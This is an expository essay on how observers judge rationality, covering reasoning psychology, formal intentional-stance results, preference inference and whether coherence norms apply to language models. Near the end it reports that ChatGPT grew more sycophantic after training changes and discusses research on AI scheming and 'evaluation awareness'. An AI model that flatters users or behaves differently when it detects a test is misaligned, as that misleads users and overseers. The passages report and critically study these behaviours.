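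Cohen modelled his account of reasoning on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says. Elqayam and Evans point out that competence in this sense is not a standard of good speech. Speakers of African American Vernacular English say "I don't know nothing", and linguists include this double negative in the dialect's grammar even if schoolteachers object to it. A similar account of reasoning would describe the rules people use without settling whether those rules are good. Stanovich adds that probability theory is a cultural invention, like writing, so nobody has a fixed ability to reason that already includes it.

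### Psychology without verdicts

Elqayam and Evans think psychologists who want to understand reasoning should stop judging it by norms, a position they call descriptivism. Nearly every reasoning task has several possible norms, as the four-card task does. Psychologists tend to choose between them by looking at what most people do, or what the ablest people do. But a fact about how people reason doesn't by itself establish how they ought to reason, a point usually credited to David Hume.

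They also think norms have distorted research. Psychologists have spent decades giving unfamiliar puzzles to untrained people instead of studying how doctors and engineers learn to reason well. Some assume that right answers come from careful thought and wrong ones from haste, although people can get an answer right by luck or intuition and can still get it wrong after working hard on it.

Elqayam and Evans accept some uses of "ought". They let psychologists say that you ought to take the second exit if you want a particular road, because that advice depends only on your goal. They also allow norms in applied work, where therapists, for example, have helped problem gamblers by teaching them probability. But Elqayam and Evans oppose treating logic or probability theory as binding on everyone, regardless of their goals.

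Elqayam's *Grounded rationality* (2012) develops this into a moderate relativism about good reasoning. Theories of bounded rationality allow for limits that all humans share. Elqayam also allows for differences between individuals, between cultures, and between a person's quick and careful thinking. For example, someone who would probably get a puzzle wrong even after ten minutes' work may serve her goals better by guessing. On this view, an observer has to find out what a particular person wants and can do before judging her, but can still say that she has failed to get what she wanted.

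### Three replies

In a commentary on Elqayam and Evans, Ulrike Hahn argues that psychologists need norms to understand behaviour. We rely on the principle of charity to interpret people and to predict what they will do. Vision researchers similarly work out how well an ideal observer could do with the light that reaches the eye. They compare this with how well people do, add human limitations to the model, and compare again.

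Hahn also denies that Oaksford and Chater infer an "ought" from an "is". Probability theory has its own justification, since people whose beliefs violate it may accept a set of bets certain to lose them money. The data from the four cards bear on whether people treat the task as a problem about probability. This is a good defence of probability theory, though it doesn't settle which question Wason's subjects *should* have been answering.

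In *Neurath's ship*, Waldmann makes the stronger claim that norms are part of what we describe when we describe reasoning. We can't explain why a scientist assigns subjects to groups at random without mentioning the rules of good experiments. Similarly, someone who makes a moral judgement is trying to say what is right, and if we leave that out, we are no longer studying moral judgement. But Waldmann warns against assuming that people follow any one philosopher's theory. In one study, people judged wrongdoing more harshly after a bitter drink than after water or a sweet drink. Waldmann says nobody would accept the taste of a drink as a reason for a moral judgement.

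In that example, an observer can criticise people without choosing a philosophical theory for them, because the bitter drink influenced their judgements and they would presumably say that it shouldn't have. Elqayam and Over report that Evans later accepted that people make errors by such standards, but attributed the errors to limited capacity rather than irrationality. This is partly a dispute about the word "irrational", but it also raises the question of how much capacity people had, which is a matter for a fitted standard.

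Stupple and Ball defend a middle position, "soft normativism", which lets psychologists use norms if the psychologists allow for context and study how each person reached an answer. Consider the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly." The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. People who correctly reject arguments like this tend to take longer, which suggests that they are looking for a counterexample. Researchers could find this pattern only by first sorting the answers into right and wrong.

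Stupple and Ball also describe an experiment by Ball in which people worked through many such arguments. Their answers became more logical with practice even when nobody told them whether they were right, and improved faster with feedback. Not everyone improved, but this is some of the best evidence that people accept the logical standard, because without feedback they had no expert to defer to.

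### Systems that cannot answer or always agree

An observer can't apply the test to a system that doesn't understand the analysis. Gilboa says his definition may be hard to apply to animals, organisations and computer programs. We could let a starling try both options again and see whether it switched, but it might switch because it had learned something new about the food, and Gilboa's test excludes new facts. An organisation can reply to criticism, but it may be unclear whose reply counts. Every member of a board might admit that its last two decisions were inconsistent, and the board might still vote the same way next time.

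Other systems agree too readily. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 64.5% of their subjects chose none of the reversed axioms, but 0.9% chose all six real axioms and all six reversed ones. These subjects were asking for both A over C and C over A. If the researchers had offered only the real axioms, these subjects would have seemed to endorse them fully.

In the experiment with 147 students, each student saw only one argument, so we don't know how many of those who changed their minds would have changed back after reading the other. An observer could show a system both arguments, in different orders, and see whether it keeps the same view. If it always agrees with whichever argument it saw last, its agreement with a correction is no evidence that its earlier choice was a mistake.

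## Why almost any behaviour can be described as rational

When a system can't answer questions, or agrees with everything it hears, an observer has only its behaviour as evidence. She can look for beliefs and goals that would make the behaviour sensible, and then judge the system by those. Dennett's lectern example showed that this can be too easy, because we can choose the lectern's beliefs to fit its behaviour. In a recent mathematical version of the intentional stance, we can do the same for every system.

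### The robot that must turn left

Consider a small robot with one light sensor. At each step it turns left if it senses light and right if it senses dark.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe such a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible series of sensations. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so she never lacks data. She then proposes an environment, a second process that receives the robot's actions and sends back sensations. At each step the environment may also produce a success signal, which the robot can't sense. The environment represents what the robot supposedly believes, so it needn't resemble the robot's real surroundings. The success signal represents what the robot supposedly wants.

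In this framework, a system's goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy would have a higher chance of this in the proposed environment, the observer may say that the system behaves as if it had those beliefs and that goal. McGregor and his co-authors call this a permissible attribution. They prove two main results:

- Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial.
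- An environment can make a policy the *only* best one if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same action after the same history.

An observer can trivially describe a robot's behaviour as rational by saying that the robot believes success is impossible. If success were impossible, every policy would have a zero chance of it, so all policies would tie for best. The same description fits a lectern or a roulette wheel, so the observer learns nothing about the robot from it.

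The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves the result about deterministic policies by designing an environment to fit the policy. Suppose each step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as the robot has always turned left in the light and right in the dark. After one wrong turn, success is no longer possible. Our robot never makes a wrong turn, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Every other policy does worse, because a robot that makes its first wrong turn at step *n* gets only *n* chances. Its probability of success is 1 − (1/4)ⁿ, which is 75% if it goes wrong at the first step and about 94% if it goes wrong at the second.

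The observer may now say that the robot believes it must turn exactly as it does or lose any chance of success. She could build a similar environment for a robot that turns the other way or drives in circles until its battery runs out.

She can't do this for a robot that acts at random. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to always turn left or always turn right. Its chance of success is the average of the two policies' chances. If turning left succeeds 60% of the time and turning right 40%, the coin-tosser succeeds 50% of the time and would do better to always turn left. If the two policies are equally good, the coin-tosser does only as well as either one.

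These results count against attempts to identify agents by some special feature of their behaviour. In 2018 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau and two colleagues proposed a statistical method for telling agents from other devices. McGregor and colleagues point out that the method works only if someone has already defined what counts as an agent and what counts as a device.

They also admit that their framework doesn't rank attributions, and they doubt that it will often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. This seems to be because the environment contains a complete copy of the policy, so anyone able to write down that environment already knows what the robot will do.

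### A second letter

An observer who attributes beliefs to a system will want those beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns. McGregor and colleagues show that this is always possible for a system with unlimited memory and computing power. Under their rule, called value-laden filtering, the attributed beliefs change by Bayes' theorem, using what the system has sensed and done, plus the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. The system can't know whether that assumption is true.

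Suppose Nora wants at least one letter to reach her sister, who has a 90% chance of living in Paris and otherwise lives in Rome. Yesterday Nora wrote to Paris, and today she can send one more letter. Writing to Paris again would leave her chance of success at 90%, while writing to Rome would raise it to 100%. She should therefore write to Rome, even though her sister is probably in Paris.

An observer may therefore say that Nora now believes her sister is in Rome, which is what she would believe if she assumed that the first letter had failed. Value-laden filtering gives this description. The observer may also say that she still thinks Paris is 90% likely and is covering the other possibility. McGregor and colleagues get this second description by rewriting the environment so that success can happen only once, after which ordinary Bayesian updating works. Both descriptions make sense of her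 letters, but they differ on where she thinks her sister lives.

### The absent-minded driver

Limits on memory change both the result about deterministic policies and the rule for updating. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver problem in 1997. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs to take the second. He has no memory, so he never knows whether he has already passed an exit.

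If the driver always exits, he leaves too early, and if he always continues, he never leaves. Suppose he exits with probability *p* each time. To succeed, he must continue once and then exit, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*. This is highest, at 25%, when *p* is 1/2. Choosing at random, by tossing a coin at each exit, is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory.

Now suppose the driver has just passed the first exit. An observer who updates the driver's supposed beliefs will conclude that he should take the next exit. A driver who exited 99% of the time would now succeed 99% of the time, but this driver will toss his coin again and succeed only half the time. His policy isn't the best one for the updated beliefs, so the observer may not attribute them to him.

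The driver isn't doing anything wrong by a fitted standard, because updating would require him to behave differently after passing an exit, and he can't tell that he has passed one. McGregor and colleagues show that the updating rule still holds for a limited system if it can switch, after one particular history, to any other policy open to it without changing its behaviour after other histories. Someone with no memory can't limit a switch to one history in this way.

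### Rational, anti-rational or goalless

In McGregor's framework, the observer assumes that the system chooses well and attributes beliefs to it that fit its behaviour. An observer can instead assume what the system knows and infer from its behaviour how well it chooses.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes every bias and blind spot. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the given behaviour.

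Here are three of the ways to divide up the robot:

| Description | Left in light | Right in light | Left in dark | Right in dark | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest score |
| Goalless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Turns left in light and right in dark, whatever the scores |

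On the first description, the robot gets everything it wants. On the second, it loses a point at every step when it could have lost none, and on the third, it has nothing to gain or lose. Watching the robot for longer won't help us choose between the descriptions, because all three predict the same turns in every situation.

Giving the robot a voice wouldn't help either, because its answers would be more behaviour that the observer could explain in the same ways. If the robot said it liked turning left in the light, she could describe it as wanting to hide this and failing. She could do the same with a person who admits to a mistake, so the acceptance test in the previous section also depends on assuming that people usually say what they think.

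Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". They also conclude from earlier work by the computer scientist Tom Everitt and his colleagues that, whatever a machine does on someone's behalf, it will fall short under some reward function by at least half the maximum possible amount. Without further assumptions, nothing rules out that this is the person's reward function.

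### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a certain woman would do is a million bits long. A description of her as a planner and a reward function can't be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function also reproduces her behaviour. We can turn the program into a "fully rational" description by adding a short instruction to score 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for anything else. The other two descriptions need similarly short additions. All three are therefore about as short as any description can be, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

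Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible description, which separates what a person wants from where they go wrong, would be longer because it would have to include how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that sensible descriptions are longer is only a conjecture, because a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible".

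Even without the conjecture, we can show that simplicity is not enough to pick out the right description of a person. We can take any description, reverse every score in the reward function, and have the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. Someone who loves her children and usually looks after them well then becomes someone who wants them to suffer and usually fails. The change adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so the two descriptions are about equally simple, but nobody would hesitate to choose the first.

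The measure depends on the programming language. A language could include a one-letter command for the description we prefer, but its designer would have to choose that description first. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't remove the problem. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three descriptions in the table, but an observer could still satisfy it by describing the robot as goalless in half of its situations and fully rational in the rest.

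### Predicting the blob and reading the program

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows everything the person would do. Real observers don't know this, so they can first choose a description, then check whether it predicts what the person does next.

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) imagine a scientist who has no concept of beliefs or goals. In her experiment, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and falls through one of two chutes, 10 centimetres apart. A small blob sits on the floor below. Within five seconds, in over 90% of trials, the blob ends up under the chute that the ball came through. She has recorded the blob's final positions and top speed, but not its path.

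Suppose the blob never moves faster than 2 centimetres a second, and a line on the floor runs midway between the chutes, 5 centimetres from each. If the blob is under a chute at five seconds, it was at most 4 centimetres away at three seconds, so it was already on that chute's side of the line. The scientist can therefore predict which side of the line the blob will be on at three seconds from where it will end up, without knowing what is inside it. We would say it is heading for the chute. McGregor and Chrisley argue that once she also knows what can affect the blob, she can predict more by asking what it would do if the world were a certain way, even if the world isn't that way. The imagined world then functions as a belief.

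Prediction gives an observer a reason to prefer some attributions to others. Nobody could have used the environment built around the robot's policy to predict its turns, because building it required knowing them. But a successful prediction doesn't show that only one description is right. If every lamp in the laboratory stands to the robot's left, "it turns left in the light" and "it turns towards lamps" predict the same behaviour until someone moves a lamp. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given all the models of the world it could have. No prediction can distinguish between the three descriptions in the table, because they all predict the same behaviour.

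Looking inside the system may help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win a big pot, and infer from his confidence that he has them. If we could read her program, we might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, as in the first case, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%, as in the second.

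We would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. Programmers usually label their variables honestly, but brains have no labels. We could also watch Alice play when she can see Bob's cards, which would tell us a lot if we assumed she was trying to get what she wanted.

### Figs and plums

Economists usually make that assumption. They suppose that a person has a stable ranking of the options and takes the best one she can afford, and then they use her choices to infer the ranking. Paul Samuelson developed this approach, known as revealed preference, in the 1930s and 1940s. Because it assumes so much, her choices can contradict it:

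| | Price of a fig | Price of a plum | She buys | She pays | Cost of the other day's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 fig, 2 plums | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 figs, 1 plum | $5 | $4 |

On Monday she bought one fig and two plums when she could have afforded two figs and a plum. On Tuesday she did the opposite. If she likes having more fruit, she can't have been indifferent between the two, since on each day she could have bought the other day's fruit and spent the spare dollar on one more piece. So no single ranking explains both purchases.

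The contradiction disappears if her circumstances or tastes changed overnight. Perhaps she had a guest on Tuesday who loves figs, or had grown tired of plums. The observer then needs one ranking for Monday and another for Tuesday, just as the starlings' choices made sense once researchers allowed for how hungry they were. Each ranking now has to explain only one purchase, so there is no second purchase for it to conflict with.

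The contradiction also disappears if the observer describes the fruit more finely. On both days, she bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. She may take a high price as a sign of quality, in which case a $2 plum and a $1 plum are different goods to her. Monday's choice was then between cheap figs and expensive plums, and Tuesday's was between expensive figs and cheap plums, so she did not have the same two baskets to choose between on both days.

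Either explanation could be true, and the observer can check by asking about guests or hiding the prices. But she risks accepting *any* difference as an explanation, even the day of the week, and then nobody would ever count as inconsistent.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome discusses this danger in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. These preferences seem circular. Maurice explains that mountains frighten him and sightseeing bores him, but that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing.

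On his account, staying at home after turning down Rome differs from staying at home after turning down the mountains. That makes four options instead of three, so his preferences no longer form a circle.

Broome accepts that this may be a good defence, but points out that if everyone could use it freely, transitivity would rule out nothing. He proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is then consistent if cowardice is a reason to avoid staying at home, but not otherwise. It would not be enough for him to say that he stays at home on different days of the week.

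To use this rule to test whether someone's preferences are rational, the observer must already know something about which preferences are rational. That may seem circular, but she needs only fairly modest judgements, such as that the day of the week makes no difference by itself. She can't get these judgements from Maurice's choices. She can't even offer him a choice between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains, because each decision offers him only one of the two trips.

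### When attention is costly

People also make choices that look inconsistent because they haven't looked carefully at their options, which may be sensible if looking takes effort. An observer who doesn't know how much effort it takes may find it hard to identify any choice as a mistake. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) provides a test that works without this knowledge. It identifies which patterns of mistakes are compatible with someone weighing the effort of getting information against its benefits.

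Suppose a woman looks at a screen of red and blue dots and guesses which colour is more common. The two answers are equally likely to be right. In some rounds a correct guess pays $2, and in others it pays $10. She is right 70% of the time when the prize is $2, but only 60% of the time when it is $10. On average, she wins 0.7 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = $7.40 from one round of each kind.

If she had swapped how much attention she paid in the $2 and $10 rounds, she would have won 0.6 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = $8.20 for the same total effort. She has therefore wasted 80 cents, however tiring she finds the dots. If she had been right more often for the larger prize, the effort of paying attention could have explained her results. She would also fail the test if she were right less than half the time, because she could do better with no extra effort by giving the opposite answer.

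The observer can find a mistake without knowing how much effort it takes the woman to concentrate. But the observer has to know which answers were correct, and has to assume that the woman wants the money and that a given level of concentration takes the same effort in both rounds. If the larger prize makes the woman too nervous to concentrate, her results may be the best she could manage.

### What the observer has to bring

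Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for what an observer must add to the behaviour before she can say what a person wants and where the person goes wrong. The tests of the fruit buyer and the dot-watcher also need assumptions about what stays the same from one choice to the next. An observer can find support for these assumptions, but she has to look beyond the choices she is trying to judge:

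| What she assumes | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The system's condition and tastes stayed the same between choices | A separate measurement, such as how much it has eaten |
| Two options are the same to it | Tests of whether it can tell them apart, and a judgement about whether the difference matters |
| It has certain beliefs about its options | Evidence of what it has been able to perceive and learn |
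| Its goals lead to behaviour in a certain way, with certain kinds of mistake | Knowledge of how it works, or cases where someone already knows its goals |
| Some goals are worth considering and others aren't | What its kind needs to survive, or what its designers built it to do |

Beliefs are especially hard to infer. McGregor and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument that we can't infer someone's preferences from her choices without knowing her beliefs, or her beliefs without knowing something about her preferences. Davidson's interpreter had the same difficulty with Ilse's words and beliefs.

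Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume in advance a rule for how goals lead to behaviour, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that their conclusions can be very sensitive to errors in that rule. A common rule is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. Under this rule, someone who makes the same mistake every time will seem to want its results.

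People nevertheless make these judgements about each other constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They also mention research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so people don't share all of these assumptions. The shared ones probably work because people resemble one another, which is also Grandy's reason for using ourselves as a model of other people. These assumptions are much less reliable for a slime mould or a robot that somebody else built.

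Even the right assumptions may leave some questions open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an observer who knows how the world responds to each action and assumes that a person chooses nearly as well as possible. She still can't tell a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) from

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β𝔼[Φ(*s*′)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and β is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Φ can assign any bounded number to each situation. Suppose β is 1, so there is no discount, and a commuter gains 10 points whenever she enters a park and loses 10 whenever she leaves it. Every route from her house to her office has the same total as before, so she will take the same route with or without these rewards. The observer can't detect them from the commuter's walks, but doesn't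 need to know about them to judge whether she chose a good route.

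## Whether norms of coherence apply to language models

An observer can gather much more evidence about a language model than about a slime mould. She can ask the model thousands of questions, restart it so that no answer affects the next, and read every number inside it. But if it answers one user that Lima is south of Quito and another that it isn't, it may be irrational because its beliefs conflict, or it may have no beliefs that could conflict.

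A language model is a network of artificial neurons that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pre-training, developers adjust the network until it predicts a huge collection of existing text well. They then usually train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether a language model is rational, irrational, or arational like a toaster. They count a system as rational only if its behaviour comes in the right way from internal states that represent the world. This is more demanding than the sense in which any machine that works properly is rational.

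### Whether a text predictor has beliefs

It is tempting to argue that a model that can name the capital of France must know it, and that whatever knows a thing believes it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing. Their own argument starts from what makes a state a belief:

1. Norms of coherence, such as the rule against contradicting oneself, apply to beliefs.
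2. A belief has truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if he isn't one, but someone who believes it does.
3. Pre-training gives a model's internal states a different standard, which is to help predict the training text. A false state that helps is doing its job.
4. So a model with only pre-training has no beliefs, and norms of coherence don't apply to it.
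5. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the standard for those states.
6. A model with such training can therefore have beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so it ought not to have them.

They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent something. They also suggest that a model could acquire truth as a standard in two other ways, through a camera that connects it to its surroundings or through pre-training on text deliberately selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

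The third step is the most doubtful. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. Li's team then trained a probe, a separate program that guesses facts from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the internal states the probe read are not beliefs about the board, since their function is to predict moves.

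But natural selection didn't shape human brains to find the truth either. If truth is the standard for human beliefs, this is presumably because those brain states helped our ancestors by being right about predators and food. The states in the Othello model also help it predict moves by being right about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like evolution to satisfy theories on which a state represents something only if a selective process produced it. This weakens the claim that a model can't acquire truth as a standard from prediction alone, though it doesn't make the states beliefs.

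Hofweber and colleagues mention a difficulty with the fifth step. Human raters reward what they think is true, so a rater who believes that a roulette wheel can be "due" to land on red will reward a falsehood. I don't think this refutes the step, since schoolteachers have the same limitation and their pupils still form beliefs.

### Credence from next-token probabilities

People hold beliefs more or less strongly, and philosophers call the strength of a belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. A language model gives probabilities to tokens, which are not the same thing as credences in whole propositions. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. An observer asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of every reply that agrees, which gives as(*p*), and of every reply that disagrees, which gives ds(*p*). The model's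 credence in *p* is then

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose a model gives these probabilities after questions about whether Lima is south of Quito:

| Reply | "Is it the case that Lima is south of Quito?" | "Is it the case that Lima is not south of Quito?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% | 20% |
| Other agreement, such as "indeed" | 10% | 4% |
| "No" | 12% | 30% |
| Other disagreement, such as "never" | 3% | 6% |
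| Anything else | 25% | 40% |

The model's credence that Lima is south of Quito is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. Using only the probability of "yes" would have given 0.5, which is too low because it ignores other ways of agreeing and counts evasive replies against the belief. The model's credence that Lima is *not* south of Quito is 0.24/0.60 = 0.4. The two credences add up to 1.2, but by the rules of probability they should add up to 1.

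To explain why this is a fault, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding up the results. Suppose a system has credence 0.8 that Lima is south of Quito and 0.4 that it isn't. These credences score 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 if Lima is south of Quito and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 if it isn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that is more accurate in every possible case. A system that aims at truth therefore has a reason to obey those rules, whatever it is made of.

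The wording of a question can still make a model look incoherent on this measure. In English, "no" in reply to a negative question may mean "no, Lima isn't south of Quito" or "no, that's wrong". A model that has learned both uses could look incoherent in the second column even though its opinion about Lima never changed. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their measure captures only revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that could lie.

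### Learning from text that contradicts itself

Unlike people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions, language models learn from text that is full of them. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model with both kinds of training is therefore subject to two conflicting requirements. If it contradicts itself, it may be either failing to be coherent or correctly modelling its training text, and its answers don't show which.

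In 2024, Hase and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the idea that rational norms have some effect on models. When Hase's group used existing methods to change the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude.

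The first result is weak support for rational norms, because a pure text predictor could produce it too. If 70% of the sentences about Ann put her in Rome and 30% put her in Oslo, a good predictor will give those cities probabilities of about 70% and 30%, and so will a sensible person who has only those sentences as evidence. The second result is hard to count against the model because, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, an editor who alters a model's internal numbers hasn't given it any evidence. They conclude that norms for changing beliefs don't yet apply to models, although the beliefs should be coherent after the change. That exemption looks less convincing for a model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, since the message works much like evidence.

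Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describes another kind of inconsistency: models often succeed at a task and then fail after a superficial change to its wording. People show framing effects too, so this doesn't establish that models lack beliefs. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction between performance and competence here. A model can get the right answer by a shortcut, or the wrong answer because something unrelated to its ability interfered, so researchers need controlled tests to find out whether its performance reflects its competence.

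### Two r's in "strawberry"

Language models were once notorious for answering that the word "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. An observer could describe this mistake in at least four ways:

| Description | Why the model answers "two" | What else the observer should find |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | It believes the spelling is "strawbery" | It misspells the word elsewhere |
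| A different task | It takes the question to be whether "berry" has one r or two | It answers "three" when the question clearly covers the whole word |
| A limit of input | It receives "straw" and "berry" as single tokens, without separate letters | It answers "three" when spaces separate the letters |
| No belief | "Two" is a common continuation of questions like this | Its answer changes with irrelevant details of wording |

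If the model has a false belief about the spelling, it has counted correctly from a wrong premise. If it is answering the question about "berry", its answer is right. The computer scientist Naomi Saphra, in her talk *Rules for Understanding Language Models*, attributes some strange blind spots to tokens. On that description, the model is arational and resembles the tick at the membrane, which couldn't tell water from blood. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that we can understand our conversations with such a machine as make-believe.

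The tests can also rule out limited input as a full explanation for a mistake. Suppose the model writes out s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y correctly but still says the word has two r's. It can produce the letters it needs, so an observer using a standard fitted to the model should ask whether it could have spelled the word before counting. If the model has beliefs at all, its belief about the spelling also conflicts with its belief about the number of r's.

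She might then point out the error and see whether the model corrects it. But *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that changes to ChatGPT's training in April 2025 made it more sycophantic. So she should also tell the model that the word has four r's, in case it agrees with everything.

Even a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a language model has no mind. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call it the "performance–existence fallacy" to infer this from poor performance. Children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

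### When to stop looking for reasons

In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the puzzle of impressive models that behave strangely with one that social scientists have long faced in studying other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist methods that social scientists developed in response. They think these methods also help us recognise when behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

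A habit of OpenAI's models shows why an observer might need such an explanation. Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, reports that users noticed GPT-5.1 calling things "goblins" soon after its release in November 2025. By April 2026, according to CSET, two training processes had together caused GPT models to mention goblins strangely often.

An observer could look for a point of view from which the model's talk of goblins made sense, as Winch did for Zande witchcraft. She could suppose that the model believed in goblins or was using the word as a joke. A joke is a reasonable guess for one conversation, but it doesn't explain why the habit grew across many conversations on unrelated subjects. The training history explains this, but it gives a cause of the habit without giving the model a reason for it, much as a bitter drink can make people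 judge wrongdoing more harshly without giving them a reason to.

A reply that has a cause can also have reasons behind it. Human reasoning has causes too, and a model that learned arithmetic from rewards may still be doing arithmetic. A pluralist can use both kinds of explanation for one reply. For example, if a model correctly explains a bug in a program but calls the bug a goblin, the observer can judge the explanation by the rules of programming and trace the word "goblin" to training.

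### Whether the beliefs belong to the model

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids some of the dispute over whether models have minds by describing them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having that belief, whether or not it really does.

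In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that on this view ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person using it. Congdon thinks ELIZA and modern models differ in kind, and that philosophers will eventually have to say which quasi-beliefs are beliefs. This matters for judging coherence because quasi-beliefs are enough for an observer to notice that two attributions conflict, but to say that the system *ought* to resolve the conflict, she also needs something like Hofweber and colleagues' argument that its states aim at truth.

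Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent we talk to is tied to a particular thread of conversation, and is not the underlying model. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend a related view. They think it is plausible that a character simulated by a model has a mind of its own. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks these characters exist only in the user's imagination, partly because several models may contribute to one conversation.

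If they are right, the model that gave two users different answers about Lima may not have contradicted itself, because the users were talking to different characters. Measurements of credence also become harder to interpret. Suppose that in 80% of conversations the character is certain that Lima is south of Quito, and in the other 20% it is certain of the opposite. Under the Minimal Assent Connection, the model could have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in these two claims. These credences obey the rules of probability, but no character is 80% confident of either claim. Saphra similarly describes language models as behaving more like populations than like individuals.

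The same problem affects claims about what models want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for describing models as having beliefs and goals when the experiments don't justify it. In one study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test of a language model. The models did better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". The name overstates this result, because a model that can identify a test transcript when asked may not think about tests when nobody has mentioned them.

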